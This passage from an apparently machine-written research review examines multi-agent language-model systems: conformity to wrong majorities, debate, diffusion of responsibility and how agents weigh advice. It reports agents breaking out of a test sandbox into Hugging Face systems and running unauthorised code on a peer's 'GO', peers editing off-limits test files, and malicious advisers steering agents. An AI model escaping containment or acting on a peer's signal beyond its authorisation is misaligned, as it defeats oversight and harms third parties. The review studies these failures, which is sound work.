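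The models could therefore weigh the facts well enough once they had them. The exchange between them failed, either because an agent never mentioned its decisive fact or because the others gave that fact too little weight. This suggests that advisers should send the executing agent their findings as well as their recommendation, so that it can decide using all the facts. But Anthropic's single agent had an easier job than most executing agents would, because none of the information it received was false.

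An executing agent may also give too little weight to facts that only one adviser reports. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) examines how groups of language models select facts from memory for a decision, and finds that the deciding model gives extra weight to facts tagged as stated by many agents. Favouring rare facts instead helps only when those facts support the right answer. If the rare fact is a misread file size, for example, the group does better to ignore it.

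Advisers can hide their judgments from each other as well as their facts. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents running on nine models first recorded a private answer and then read ambiguous comments from their peers. Many agents whose private answers were right moved publicly towards what they took to be the group's view, though they had seen no vote and the recorded private answers could contradict that view. Revealing those answers fixed many of the failures, though it may not have done so by correcting the agents' beliefs about their peers. Still, a system can easily record each adviser's answer before any discussion.

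More advisers bring more facts but also more ways to misread them. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees one part of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the correct country, while a group of 64 split between two. A split is less dangerous than a false consensus for an agent acting on the group's advice, because the disagreement shows that something needs checking.

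### Leaving the check to somebody else

When three advisers all report that a backup finished, each may have assumed that another had checked. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents by comparing each team with a single agent running on the same model.

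In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a perfect program that treated 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharged everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

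Each team had a project manager and eight coders who couldn't message each other. The manager divided the program into eight parts and assigned one to each coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

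In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. A model with a small gap on one task may therefore have a larger one on another.

To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some coders noticed a problem but left it alone because it was outside their part of the work. This can be sensible for an agent with a narrow assignment, but if every agent does it, none of them takes responsibility for the overall result.

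The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of it disappears once the analysis accounts for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change from the ordinary team | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, in points | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (possibly chance) | 74% |
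| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any file, whoever had written it. The written specification probably worked differently, by making each coder more cautious. It didn't lead the agents to test more. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although on the recommender it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

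Reviews did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety was no more reliable. Responsibility seems to need a single owner with the power to act on it.

An independent ethics lead had a similar effect across ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious. With Opus 4.1, a team with such a lead wrote proposals that were more ethical than a single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller to begin with.

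The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good on the sepsis task but weaker on the recommender, where testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, and the model that labelled the transcripts was given the outcome of each run, though it had to support every label with a quotation. The single agent's choice isn't correct by definition either, since an owner might reasonably balance the goals differently. But an owner who had seen only the single agent's work would get something quite different from the team.

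In the backup case, the equivalent remedy is to make one adviser responsible for checking that the backup exists, and to let it stop the deletion. The executing agent would then know which adviser's report is based on a check. If no adviser has that job, the agent may receive three messages saying "finished" when nobody has checked.

### Does discussion add information or only move votes?

Developers often have AI advisers debate before answering. Each agent proposes an answer, reads what the others wrote, and revises its own. After a few rounds of this, the agents vote. Choi and colleagues, in *Debate or Vote* (2025), separated the effect of debate from that of voting. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that others had credited to debate.

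They also gave a theoretical reason. In their model, agents revise their beliefs according to the answers they see, and these beliefs form a martingale, which means that their expected value after a round of debate equals their value before it. If the agents on average give the right answer a probability of 80% before a round, they are expected to give it 80% afterwards. A particular group may move towards the truth or away from it, but debate does not bring groups closer to the truth on average.

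This makes unanimity after a debate much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose again that three advisers have independent signals, each right 80% of the time, and that the odds are even beforehand. If all three say "finished", the probability that they are right depends on how they came to agree.

| How the three advisers came to agree | Probability that the backup finished |
|---|---|
| Each answered separately | 98.5% |
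| They discussed it, and any dissenter joined the majority | 89.6% |
| They answered in turn, as in the cascade model | 85.7% |
| They discussed it until all agreed, with no pull towards the truth | 80% |

The bottom row follows from the martingale property. If the expected share of right answers stays at 80% and the advisers always end up unanimous, they must all be right 80% of the time and all be wrong the other 20%. The discussion has then reduced the group's reliability to that of a single adviser.

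The model leaves out the purpose of debate, which is to let agents point out each other's mistakes or cite documents the others haven't read. Choi and colleagues themselves found that debate became more useful when they biased the revisions towards corrections. Debate should also help when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find, as with a proof or working code. That may be why Li and colleagues' forecasting agents did better with private documents.

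*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Faulty reasoning was equally common in both, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. A wrong framing persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Consensus problems rose in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a result from a tool.

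Some of this contrast is true by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to correct it. Pitre and colleagues also made more informative comparisons, changing one feature of the system while keeping the questions the same. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped agents from switching back and forth but didn't make them right more often. The agents ran on fairly small open-weight models, so stronger models may fail less, but the gain from retrieval fits the idea that debate needs new evidence.

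Agents may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares groups of agents with the human groups they stand in for and finds more consensus among the agents. A developer who ends a debate as soon as the agents agree may therefore end it too soon.

Having a judge review the discussion doesn't necessarily fix this. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read a shared feed of truthful material and inferred a connection that nobody had verified. They accepted the resulting rumour more than half the time, both when the group decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the reports. As agents summarise each other's reports, an inference can end up stated as fact. The paper suggests recording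 which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added. With such a record, an executing agent could see that "the backup has finished" began as "the backup job started at two and usually takes an hour".

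## Do agents follow a wrong majority, and can this be cured?

When its advisers agree on a wrong answer, the executing agent still has to decide whether to follow them. Psychologists have studied this situation in people since 1951, when Solomon Asch had volunteers compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives the volunteers' error rates as 2.8% with one actor, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three, after which the effect levelled off.

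*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) report similar tests on language models. The prompts listed answers from other participants, all naming the same wrong option. Every model tested sometimes conformed, giving up its own answer for the group's. GPT-4o gave up 24% of its correct answers this way, and 38% when the same participants had answered earlier questions correctly.

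### How often do agents give in?

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. It then got the question again in a prompt that said what other AI assistants had answered but left out its own first answer. It had to reply without working anything out first.

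The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice across 57 subjects), GPQA (multiple choice in advanced science), and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no options). The table shows how often a model replaced its own correct answer with the assistants' wrong one.

| What the other assistants said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three gave the same wrong answer, one the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
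| Four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four did so and said they were absolutely certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four did so and added a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

A single wrong assistant had about half the effect of four on MMLU, and more than half on the other two sets.

A correct dissenter helped, and probably little of the drop from 22.8% to 15.3% came from having one fewer wrong voice. When the fourth assistant gave a different wrong answer, models kept only about 1.5 points more of their correct MMLU answers, which could be chance. Hearing the right answer therefore seems to matter more than hearing disagreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found a far larger effect in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, where one dissenter who argued for the right answer cut the rate at which the model gave in by 54 to 73 percentage points.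 But Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave the participants group labels and found that a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference. So an owner can't count on one dissenting adviser to stop the executing agent from following a wrong majority.

The assistants were less persuasive on all three sets when they said they were certain. Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite in smaller models, so the effect may depend on the model or the wording. The assistants were slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason, and Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models respond to the content of a message rather than its conviction. However, the reason given was "It aligns with the standard interpretation", which has almost no content, and it increased conformity on MMLU in only 14 of the 23 models. We can therefore learn little from this result about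 how an agent would respond to a real argument.

Pointing out that advisers agree can make an agent much more likely to accept their wrong answer. When Llama 3.1 8B read three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer, it accepted that answer 36% of the time. This rose to 81% when Kumarappan and Mujoo added a sentence saying that all three agreed, although the arguments already made that clear. An orchestrator that adds "all three advisers confirm this" to an instruction may be putting a lot of pressure on the agent without giving it any new evidence.

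The models varied widely in how often they conformed. Facing four wrong assistants on MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B abandoned 1.8% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite abandoned 83.7%. More accurate models conformed less, and every model conformed more on subjects where it was less accurate, but size did not predict conformity among these models. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. But even among answers that a model had kept against one wrong assistant, four wrong assistants overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

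Giving in to a majority isn't always bad reasoning. Suppose the executing agent is 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) that the backup has not finished, but four advisers, each right 80% of the time, say that it has. If they checked separately, their messages favor "finished" by 4⁴ = 256 to 1. Weighed against the agent's own 4 to 1, that leaves odds of 64 to 1 that the backup has finished, so the agent should change its mind. If all four are repeating one log, their messages count as only one, and the odds are even. The prompts didn't include how the assistants had reached their answers, so the conformity rates show how strongly models depend on what others say, but not whether they weigh it badly.

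### What does it cost to make an agent stand firm?

An agent that never changed its mind would resist every wrong majority but also reject every correction. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when all four assistants assert the same wrong one. Receptivity is how often it drops a wrong answer when all four assert the right one. Without any remedy, the models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity on MMLU.

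Hussain and Nielbo then tried five remedies that change the prompt but still require an immediate answer. In the table, the first two come from Zhu and colleagues, the next two from Weng and colleagues, and the last from Hussain and Nielbo, who hoped it would improve both rates.

| Remedy | What changes in the prompt | Resistance on MMLU, in points | Receptivity on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
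| Devil's Advocate | One of the four assistants gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | The model should focus on the question and ignore how others framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | The model is an independent expert who doesn't defer to agreement | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | The model should reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
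| Anchored Reconsideration | The model should change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |

Every remedy that clearly raised resistance on MMLU also lowered receptivity. On a plot of the two rates, the five remedies and the unmodified prompt lie close to a straight downward line for each set of questions. On MMLU, receptivity falls by about two percentage points for each percentage point gained in resistance. Six data points are few for fitting a line, but the slope is also downward within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other sets.

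Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that a right group and a wrong group look alike in the prompt, so an instruction to rely less on the group applies to both. Even so, models with no remedy adopted the group's answer on MMLU less often when it was wrong (23% of the time) than when it was right (59%). This is probably because they were more confident in their correct answers, since Zhu and colleagues found that models give in more often when they are less confident. The remedies did not widen this gap on MMLU or GPQA, where all five reduced the adoption of right answers more than the adoption of wrong ones.

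Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with its advisers. Suppose that one side is always right and that all mistakes are equally bad. Reflection then saves 7.9 correct answers for every 100 disagreements in which the agent is right, and loses 15.3 for every 100 in which the advisers are right. It makes the agent more accurate overall only if the agent is right in more than 15.3 / (15.3 + 7.9) = 66% of the disagreements. An executor that sees the whole task history, as in Fusion-MoA, might meet that condition. A VeriMAP executor sees only its own subtask, so it probably wouldn't meet it when it disagrees with the planner about the overall job.

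The loss of receptivity also varies with the questions. On SimpleQA, Reflection raised resistance by 10.0 points and lowered receptivity by 8.0. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the gain and the loss were roughly equal. Asking the models to reconsider after seeing six peers' answers cut the share of correct answers lost to a wrong group from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected by a right group from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models mostly went back to their first answer, whether or not it was right.

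The claim in the title of Qu and colleagues' paper is less secure. A wrong group raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 points, while a right group raised the rate of helpful ones by only 19. But the researchers measured both increases from a baseline in which three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Those three correct peers already help a model keep its right answers and correct some wrong ones, so the comparison overstates the effect of a wrong group and understates that of a right group. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder.

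### Does reasoning or a tool result help?

Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity in 12 open-weight models, from 13.3% to 6.7%. But they tested only groups that gave wrong answers, so the models may have become better at judging answers or just less likely to follow any group. Hussain and Nielbo could distinguish between these explanations. They showed models the same four answers but asked them to work through the question before replying.

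| Questions | Resistance without and with reasoning | Receptivity without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 20 subjects where one can work out the answer | 70.7% → 77.9% | 62.9% → 72.5% |
| MMLU, 37 subjects that mostly need recall | 76.3% → 77.1% | 57.9% → 56.7% |
| GPQA | 41.1% → 45.8% | 70.0% → 60.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% → 23.7% | 94.3% → 86.9% |

Asking for reasoning raised both rates only in the first row, which covers subjects such as mathematics, physics and formal logic. Hussain and Nielbo argue that a derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the group. SimpleQA answers can't be derived. GPQA answers can be, but these models answered only 37% of the questions correctly, so their derivations were often wrong, and asking for reasoning did no better than the other instructions.

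The gain in receptivity is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo also divided the 57 subjects after seeing the pattern, although a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of them the same way. In addition, they picked out each model's wrong answers when it was answering without reasoning. With reasoning, a model would have corrected some of those mistakes without any assistants. The first row may therefore show better arithmetic more than better use of advice, though the distinction matters little to someone who only needs the right answer.

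In Qu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% but also made the models accept fewer corrections. The models still had access to the reasoning behind their first answer, and Qu and colleagues suggest that the models kept following this reasoning even when it was wrong. If so, it may be better to give an agent its evidence than its earlier conclusion.

Another remedy compares the advisers' arguments at the points where they diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that this method picked the right answer on 65% of grade-school maths problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, compared with 7% for an ordinary model acting as judge. The method was also right in 97% of the cases where the majority was right, so it did not simply favour minorities. But it needs at least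 one adviser with the right answer, so it cannot correct a unanimous error.

Hussain and Nielbo infer that a tool call should work better than reasoning, because its result doesn't depend on the model completing a derivation. They did not test this, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent sticks with a correct tool result when the rest of the group unanimously gives a wrong answer. In such an experiment on the backup case, the query would return "no backup found" while all three advisers insisted that the backup had finished.

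*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents follow a wrong majority. Its agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Teams of three repaired software, sharing files and a message board, and usually verified a teammate's claim before it affected their work. In 104 separate runs, a single agent received a message that a peer had edited an off-limits test file, and none of the agents did the same. These results are encouraging for current models, but Zhang did not plant a false consensus, and copying a peer's rule-breaking is different from believing a peer's report.

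Agents seem to give tool results a lot of weight. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that agents adopted a prediction tool's output wholesale, and that stronger models did so more completely. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes the same tendency with web search, a subagent and a code executor. Neither paper tests a tool against advisers who disagree with it. However, Pitre and colleagues' debating agents were more likely to ignore a tool result after agreeing with each other too early.

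An agent may also trust a tool result because of its label rather than its evidence. Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama 3.1 8B the same wrong answers, with the same arguments, either in an ordinary user message or as tool output. The model gave in 76% of the time with the user message and 98% of the time with the tool output. If a system delivers subagents' reports as tool results, the executing agent may mistake an adviser's opinion for a check.

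### An executing agent that kept its plan

The executor in Fusion-MoA had the opposite tendency, keeping its plan in 10 of the 12 rounds in which its advisers proposed a different step. Yang and colleagues also compared the memo with the executor's next action. They found that the executor changed or replaced its planned action in 3 of the 12 rounds with contrary advice (25%) and in 30 of the 75 rounds in which the advisers had only confirmed the plan (40%). Contrary advice therefore had no visible effect on whether the executor stuck to its plan.

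The executor may have been right to ignore the advice. It read about 61,000 tokens of task history and other input per call, while an adviser read about 1,200, and the system presented the reviews to it as suggestions. Nobody established which of the proposed steps would have worked, so the executor's receptivity can't be calculated. Yang and colleagues also relied on AI-assisted labels. The two labelling passes agreed on how the executor had responded in 15 of the 20 rounds with substantive advice. The researchers settled disagreements in favour of the weaker response, which may have made the executor seem less responsive than it was.

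The executor also never faced proposals from all three advisers at once. In nine of the 12 rounds, only one adviser proposed anything, and the executor kept its plan every time. In the other three rounds, two advisers made proposals, and the executor took up part of the advice in two of those rounds. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with an executor that responds to how many advisers object. Anyone who builds such a system should check whether the executor ever follows good advice, because if it doesn't, the advisers are a waste of money.

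### From quiz questions to real tasks

In most of these experiments, the peers were a few scripted lines of text. A real adviser can cite a file, answer a question or withdraw a claim, which could make its wrong advice more persuasive and its right advice more useful. The same problem also appears when agents exchange views. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that consultation on medical questions made agents agree more often, but made their agreement a worse guide to when they should hand over the decision.

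An agent that gives in may still partly hold its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines models' internal activity and finds that in three of four models, some agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their first answer. Asking an agent whether it now agrees may therefore not reveal what it would have said alone.

Quiz questions also differ from questions about the state of a task. A model may remember a country's capital from its training, but it can't know whether last night's backup finished without looking. An executing agent that hasn't looked has no answer of its own, which makes the backup case more like SimpleQA than MMLU. Even within SimpleQA, models gave in more often when the answer was a number (77.5%) than when it was a person's name (59.8%). The conformity rates also describe models that had to answer immediately, without checking,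 on quizzes where a wrong answer destroyed nothing. An agent with database access can hold off until it has checked.

Hussain and Nielbo's models are also much weaker than the best current ones. Frontier models can still give in to a majority, though one would expect them to do so less, since more accurate models gave in less. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between two of the candidate words (alongside two filler options), first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the one it had chosen less often.

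With ten participants, the share of answers using the group's word rose by 49 percentage points if the model had often used that word itself. For words the model had never used, the share rose by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and by 0 if it was far from it. For words the models already used, the rise was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5, at 33 points, and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 73. Increasing the group from five participants to ten made little difference on average.

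Several words can suit the same blank, so these shifts aren't necessarily errors. But they suggest that frontier models reject a group's far-fetched answers and often accept its plausible ones. For example, any agent that knows a backup was running would find "The backup has finished" plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou conclude that a few agents proposing a series of small, plausible steps could move a model further than a large group asserting something far from the model's view, though they did not test such a series.

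## Can an agent tell which advisers to trust?

Prompts that make an agent resist bad advice tend to make it reject good advice too. To avoid this, the agent has to judge which claims, or which advisers, deserve belief. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for making this judgment, which protect them from false information. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still watch where others are heading, and watch more closely when somebody behaves oddly. Vigilance of this kind rules out blind trust, but it is compatible with trust and helps make it safe.

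A listener can judge a claim by its content or its source. To judge the content, the listener mostly asks whether the claim fits what it already believes. If a backup usually takes an hour and this one started ten minutes ago, the claim that it has finished doesn't fit, whoever makes it. To judge the source, the listener asks whether the speaker is competent, meaning it has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information. An adviser that never looked at the storage isn't competent to say whether the backup has finished, even if it is excellent at writing code.

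Sperber and colleagues also consider claims that contradict what the listener believes. The listener can reject the claim if the source seems unreliable, or drop the belief if it was weak and the source is an authority. A listener who is confident in both the source and the belief has to give up one of them, and it may not be clear which. The executing agent is in this position if normally reliable advisers tell it that a backup started ten minutes ago has already finished. A query would settle the matter, but an agent that can't run one has to judge the claim and the advisers itself.

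### Do models use their own judgment of advice?

An incident in July 2026 shows how badly an agent can misjudge a source. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) recounts how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

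Robinson and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in three settings. The agent had to find a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses (four tasks), pick the best of several online listings and avoid a scam (ten tasks), or merge the right one of four proposed code fixes (ten tasks). A single adviser, running on GPT-5, had the right answer and tried either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent was told only that an external adviser was making suggestions. In one task, a seller offered a classic car at about half the price of similar ones. The helpful adviser urged caution, while the malicious one praised the listing and told the agent to keep the savings.

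| Setting | Success with no adviser | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a download | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Merging code | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Bad advice cut success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. The figures for single models are rough, since one download task changes a model's score by 25 points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to 0% on the download tasks, a difference of three tasks. But bad advice hurt every model on average, and being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from it.

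The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged −0.473 for bad advice and +0.537 for good advice, and all six models could tell the two apart on average. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust it naively. They suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to go along with others, though they did not test this. The models may also have followed some bad advice because they misjudged it, since averages do not show individual mistakes.

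Other researchers have also found that models can judge evidence correctly and still not act on that judgment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models reliably spotted fabricated statistics shown on their own, but accepted them when combining several sources. Some noted in their reasoning that a statistic was fabricated, yet still endorsed its source. Anthropic likewise concludes that every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but that the models weren't disposed to act on this without prompting.

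### A remedy that keeps track of trust

As a remedy, Robinson and colleagues propose splitting the decision into three separate queries to the model, so that the agent uses its own evaluation. In one, the model extracts the recommended action from the advice. In another, it estimates the value v of that action without seeing the advice, so persuasive wording can't affect the estimate. In the third, it picks an action as if there were no adviser.

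A short calculation combines the answers using the agent's trust in the adviser, λ, and the agent's skill, τ. Trust starts at 0.5 and changes with each piece of advice, while skill stays fixed at the agent's estimated success rate without advice. Suppose the agent's skill is 0.7 and it rates the first advised action at −0.8.

1. The value becomes two likelihoods. The likelihood that a benevolent adviser would recommend this action is (1 + v) / 2 = 0.1, and the likelihood for a malicious adviser is the remainder, 0.9.
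2. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the adviser is benevolent: 0.1λ / (0.1λ + 0.9(1 − λ)). With λ at 0.5, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1.
3. Trust moves part of the way towards that probability: new λ = λ + α × |v| × (probability − λ). The step size α is 0.5, so the new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.34. The factor |v| means that a nearly neutral rating hardly changes trust.
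4. The agent's own choice scores τ, the advised action scores λ, and an action that is both scores the sum. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Since 0.7 is more than 0.34, it ignores the advice.

Suppose instead that the agent rates the first advised action at +0.5. The likelihood for a benevolent adviser is 0.75, Bayes' rule also gives a probability of 0.75, and trust rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5625. This is still below 0.7, so the agent ignores advice it has just rated as good. Trust would pass 0.7 only after four such suggestions in a row. In the shopping and code settings, the agent makes only one decision, so the adviser cannot build trust over several suggestions. A single suggestion can raise trust from 0.5 to 0.7 only if the agent rates it at about 0.9 or higher.

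The remedy raised success by 36.4 points under bad advice and lowered it by 17.2 under good advice. Robinson and colleagues compared it with simply warning the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and telling the agent to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was right. The warning raised success by 18.1 points under bad advice and lowered it by 15.6 under good advice.

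| What the agent does | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes advice with no remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Gets the warning | 49% | 76% |
| Uses the Bayesian remedy | 67% | 74% |
| Has no adviser | 71% | 71% |

The last two rows are close together. With the remedy, the agent does almost as well under bad advice as it would alone, but it gains little from good advice. By these averages, an agent would do better with no adviser than with the remedy if less than about 61% of the advice is good. If more than about 68% is good, it would do better to take advice without the remedy. Between those figures, the remedy does best, but by less than half a point.

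A lower skill setting (τ) makes the remedy more useful in some tasks. If τ is 0.5, an agent making a single decision follows any advice that it rates above zero. In the shopping and code settings, success then averaged 57% with bad advice and 97% with good advice, compared with 67% for an agent alone. If good and bad advice are equally common, the overall average is 77%, compared with 71% when τ is set to the agent's actual skill. Robinson and colleagues recommend using the actual skill, which seems too cautious for these tasks.

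In the download setting, with τ at 0.5, agents succeeded only 46% of the time under bad advice and 33% under good advice, compared with 79% when they worked alone. The models rated even the right links at only +0.05 on average, probably because the whole environment looked dangerous, so the calculation often classified a helpful adviser as harmful. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning worked better than the remedy under bad advice.

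The remedy therefore depends on how well the agent can rate an action without outside information. In the backup case, a model that can't see the storage has no sound basis for rating the deletion, so its trust in the adviser would rest on a guess. The agent also never rates its own choice under this remedy. It could rate both actions and take the one it rates higher, but Robinson and colleagues don't report testing this.

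### Can advisers expose each other?

An agent with several advisers can compare their reports even when it can't observe the facts. Anthropic tested this in the experiment with four scouts. The scouts described overlapping parts of the world, and the listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions from their reports. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

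Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, while "Learn who lies" ignores the lying scout once two others have contradicted it. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule, so models seem to be getting better at discounting a liar's reports.

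An agent can detect a liar by comparing overlapping reports. Suppose three scouts report on the same road, which is equally likely to be open or closed. Each scout is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two say the road is open and one says it's closed. The probability that the lone scout is wrong and the other two are right is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the probability of the reverse is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 against the lone scout. One contradiction might be an honest mistake, but a scout that others keep contradicting is probably unreliable.

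The listener can then use a source's record to judge claims that nobody else can confirm. If a scout has lied about three roads that other scouts also saw, the listener should doubt its report on a fourth road that only that scout has seen. This method needs more than two scouts, because with only two, the listener can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree.

The method also fails if the other scouts share an error. Suppose the two scouts who agree are reading the same map, so they are always right or wrong together. The probability that only the lone scout is wrong is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that only the other two are wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The lone scout and the pair are equally likely to be the ones in error, but a rule that drops any scout contradicted by two others would still drop the lone scout.

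In the backup case, two advisers might read a log that recorded success too early, while a third lists the files and finds no backup. An agent that used this rule would stop listening to the only adviser that had checked the files. It would then be more likely to repeat the mistake, because it would rely on the two that read the log. The scouts in Anthropic's experiment could not cause this problem, because all of them except the liar reported the truth. Language models can cause it because they often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

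An agent can't tell which advisers to trust just by becoming more or less sceptical of all of them. Anthropic points out that its listener had to discount one unreliable scout, while its groups whose facts were spread among members had to believe the one member who knew something decisive. Human institutions use more specific rules. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. An equivalent rule for the executing agent would be to ask how each adviser got its information before counting how many agree.

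### Does an adviser's record help?

An agent could also judge advisers by how often they have been right before. Models seem good at reading such records. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw a history of their interactions with four peers, and most of them picked out the most reliable peer over 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions. On the harder GPQA questions, frontier models still did so more than 85% of the time. Two small models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

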